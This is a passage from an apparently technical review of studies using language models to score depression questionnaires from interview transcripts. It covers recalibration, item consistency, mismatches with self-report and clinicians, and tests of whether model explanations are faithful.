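Lin then ran the same procedure once on the 86 newer E-DAIC interviews, using 440 raters that saw only the participants' words. Disagreement among raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 was again 40%. Choice of model explained 26.2% of the variation, and stable differences between people explained 13.0%. This is good evidence that the result wasn't peculiar to the first 189 people, but weaker evidence about other clinics, because the same laboratory collected both sets with a similar interview.

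### Recalibrating with 40 people's answers

A clinic could ask some of its own patients to fill in the questionnaire and adjust the cut-off to their answers. Lin simulated this with 40 randomly chosen participants, repeating the draw 200 times. One rule chose the cut-off that flagged about as many of the 40 as had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Lin tested it on everyone else:

| | Accuracy | Disagreement between raters | Median sensitivity |
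|---|---|---|---|
| First 189 interviews, before | 61% | 40% | 83% |
| First 189 interviews, after | 75% | 20% | 56% |
| New 86 interviews, before | 59% | 40% | 91% |
| New 86 interviews, after | 75% | 21% | 62% |

Accuracy did improve, but from a low level. About 70% of the first group screened negative, so a program that flagged nobody would have been just as accurate as that percentage. Recalibration also missed more of the people who screened positive. A rule that identified at least 80% of the positive cases among the 40 had a sensitivity of 78% on the others, but its accuracy was only 68% and raters still disagreed on 27%. Lin added these analyses after seeing the confirmation results and treats them as exploratory.

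As with the thresholds for Chen's symptom counts, a clinician would also need to see the new cut-off, because it can change the label without changing the item scores or the reasons given for them.

### Why coherent item scores are weak evidence

An item-by-item explanation can look convincing because its parts are consistent with each other. For example, low mood, lost interest and poor concentration might all receive high scores, each with a sensible reason. Cronbach's alpha measures this kind of consistency and approaches 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the others.

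Lin's raters had a median alpha of 0.91, almost the same as the 0.911 for the participants' own answers in E-DAIC, so a model's scores can be as consistent as those from a real questionnaire. But the most consistent raters were no better at identifying people who had screened positive, since the correlation between alpha and AUC across raters was only 0.02, and −0.06 in the confirmation set.

In an extreme case, a model might give every item a 2 when an interview seems gloomy and a 0 when it seems cheerful. Its alpha would be exactly 1, though it made only one judgement per interview. It could still write a different reason for each of the eight scores if asked to explain them.

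Alpha was more useful for comparing settings of one model, where its median correlation with AUC was 0.51, or 0.34 in the confirmation set. Agreement between differently worded instructions correlated more strongly with AUC, at 0.71 across raters and 0.67 in the confirmation set. But choosing each model's settings by this agreement worked no better than using the questionnaire's own wording with digits as answers.

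A tester could check whether a sleep score contains information about sleep by comparing people with the same PHQ-8 total but different answers about sleep. If the model's sleep scores are the same for both groups, they probably reflect a general impression. That impression may not be specific to depression. Only 4% of Lin's raters produced scores that correlated significantly more strongly with the PHQ-8 than with a questionnaire on post-traumatic stress. The two questionnaires correlated at 0.84 in this group, so the data can't show which condition the models were responding to.

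### When the model and the questionnaire disagree

Moon and colleagues examined mismatches case by case. They trained DepressLLM on transcripts in which Korean participants described a happy memory and a painful one. The model predicts a PHQ-9 total, then writes an explanation and lists the phrases that supposedly influenced the prediction. They counted a total of 5 or more as depression, below the usual cut-off of 10.

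Two psychiatrists reviewed 16 cases in which the model was highly confident but disagreed with the person's PHQ-9 result. Both sided with the model in 12 cases and they disagreed with each other in the remaining four. These cases illustrate different reasons for a mismatch:

| PHQ-9 total, reported | Predicted | What the explanation cites | Psychiatrists' verdicts | Comment in the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
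| 2 | 10 | Wanting to die, crying alone | Moderate; severe | Resignation may have led the person to under-report symptoms |
| 0 | 10 | Hopelessness, panic attacks | Normal; severe | One psychiatrist thought the model had mistaken past symptoms for current ones |
| 1 | 24 | A suicide attempt, hopelessness, worthlessness | Moderate; moderate | The transcript contains little about current mood |
| 5 | 0 | Enjoyment of work and daily life | Normal; normal | The PHQ-9 total probably reflects symptoms unrelated to mood |

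In the first case the questionnaire may be wrong, and in the second the model may be. The third may lack information. A total of 1 means that the person reported only one symptom, on several days. The explanation names suicidal thoughts, hopelessness and worthlessness, which belong to three different items, so at least two of them contradict the person's answers about the last two weeks. But one of the quoted statements, "That was the time I wanted to die the most", is about the past, so the quotation could be accurate and the PHQ-9 answers honest.

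Moon and colleagues suggest that the model's confident predictions may sometimes reflect clinical reality better than the questionnaire does. The psychiatrists' review only weakly supports this. The psychiatrists read the same transcripts as the model, so they had no more information about the person's recent life than it did. They were also coauthors who commented on the model's explanations, which may have influenced their verdicts. They reviewed only cases where the model and the questionnaire disagreed. A fairer review would hide the predictions from the psychiatrists, include cases where the two agreed, and add a new interview about the last two weeks.

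The review is more convincing about the model's weaknesses. Both psychiatrists accepted the label of depression for a woman whose son had died fifteen years earlier, but they thought the model had given too much weight to words anyone might use about a dead child. In other cases, they wanted the model to indicate that the transcript contained too little information.

To look for questionnaire errors on a larger scale, Tieleman and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 search 750 Ash transcripts for statements that contradicted the user's PHQ-9 score. It found such statements in 10.1% of transcripts, and in 33.3% of those from users who scored below 5. Only about 3% of users scored that low, so the 33.3% figure probably comes from about 24 people. They also found that 7.1% of users gave the same answer to every item. This can be a sign of carelessness, but someone with severe depression might honestly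 choose "nearly every day" throughout.

Clinicians did not make these judgements, and all the researchers work for the company that develops Ash. Timing could also explain some of the contradictions, because users filled in the questionnaire before their first conversation and the transcripts cover the following week. Someone who had been sleeping well could truthfully answer 0 for sleep problems and then complain about insomnia a few days later.

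A mismatch can also arise because two instruments count different things. *ADAPTS* (Vail, Cicconet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a separate language-model agent for each symptom searches the whole interview, writes a justification and gives a score. The researchers compared the scores for 204 interviews with clinicians' ratings on the Hamilton scale instead of with self-report. In one version, they told the agents to follow clinical conventions, such as not counting insomnia with a clear external cause. Under this rule, a new parent woken every night by a baby could correctly answer 3 for sleep on the PHQ-9 and correctly be scored 0 on the Hamilton scale.

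Clinicians' ratings contain errors too. Vail and colleagues asked a senior clinician to rescore recordings with large discrepancies, without seeing the earlier scores. The system's scores differed from the senior clinician's by a total of 22 points, and the original human ratings differed by 26. The gap is small and comes from deliberately selected cases, but it shows that a single clinician's rating, used in place of self-report, can still be a faulty reference.

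### From a matching score to a faithful explanation

Each kind of match with self-report supports a different conclusion, and each can also come about in another way:

| What matches | What it supports | How else it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| The total | The model estimated overall severity well | Errors on different items cancelled out |
| An item score | The model correctly estimated how often the person reported this symptom | The model chose a common answer or inferred it from general severity |
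| An item score, with relevant evidence | The person reported the symptom and the text gives a reason to believe it | The model based the score on something else and also cited a relevant passage |

The last row is the strongest result, and Chen and Peng give an example from E-DAIC. Their system gave participant 716 a score of 3 for low mood and 2 for feelings of failure, matching the participant's own answers. For low mood, it cited two passages, one of which includes "You can say I hit rock bottom." For failure, it cited three passages about guilt, regret and family problems. Chen and Peng define a measure of item agreement but report results only for totals and screening decisions, so readers can't tell how typical this one selected case is.

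The system's rationale for the score of 3 cites "frequent and strong evidence", but frequent mentions of a symptom, whether in an interview or in posts, don't show that the person had it nearly every day. The score happens to match, but a reader could not have worked it out from the quotations.

The quotations may also omit information the model used. The agent that scores mood can receive up to 24 interview exchanges, as well as labels from a separate program that estimates depression from the participant's voice. Removing all voice information lowered the number of correct screening decisions only from 45 to 44 out of 56, so voice probably had little effect on most decisions. It could still have affected this score, and a reader could not tell from the cited passages.

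Tang and colleagues tested more directly which inputs their model used by swapping one type of input between participants and counting how many predicted totals changed. Swapping transcripts changed 81% to 82% of the totals, swapping video changed 5%, and swapping audio changed none. An explanation that attributed this model's score to a flat voice would therefore be wrong about the model, even if it fit the person's answers and a clinician's impression.

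Lin's reversed answer letters show that the labels on the options can also influence a score. If a score falls from 2 to 1 because A now stands for "nearly every day", the patient's interview and PHQ-8 answers have not changed. One of the two scores may match the patient's self-report, but an explanation that cites only the interview does not show why they differ.

A mismatch with the person's PHQ-9 answers doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful either. If someone under-reports insomnia on the questionnaire, a model may score it higher than they did, and the explanation may still correctly identify a complaint about sleep as the evidence the model used.

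For participant 716, a tester could replace the two passages about low mood with neutral answers, rerun the model and see whether its score of 3 falls. The tester could then restore the passages, remove the voice labels and run the model again. The participant's own answer would be 3 in every run, so only a change in the model's score would indicate which of these inputs the model had used.
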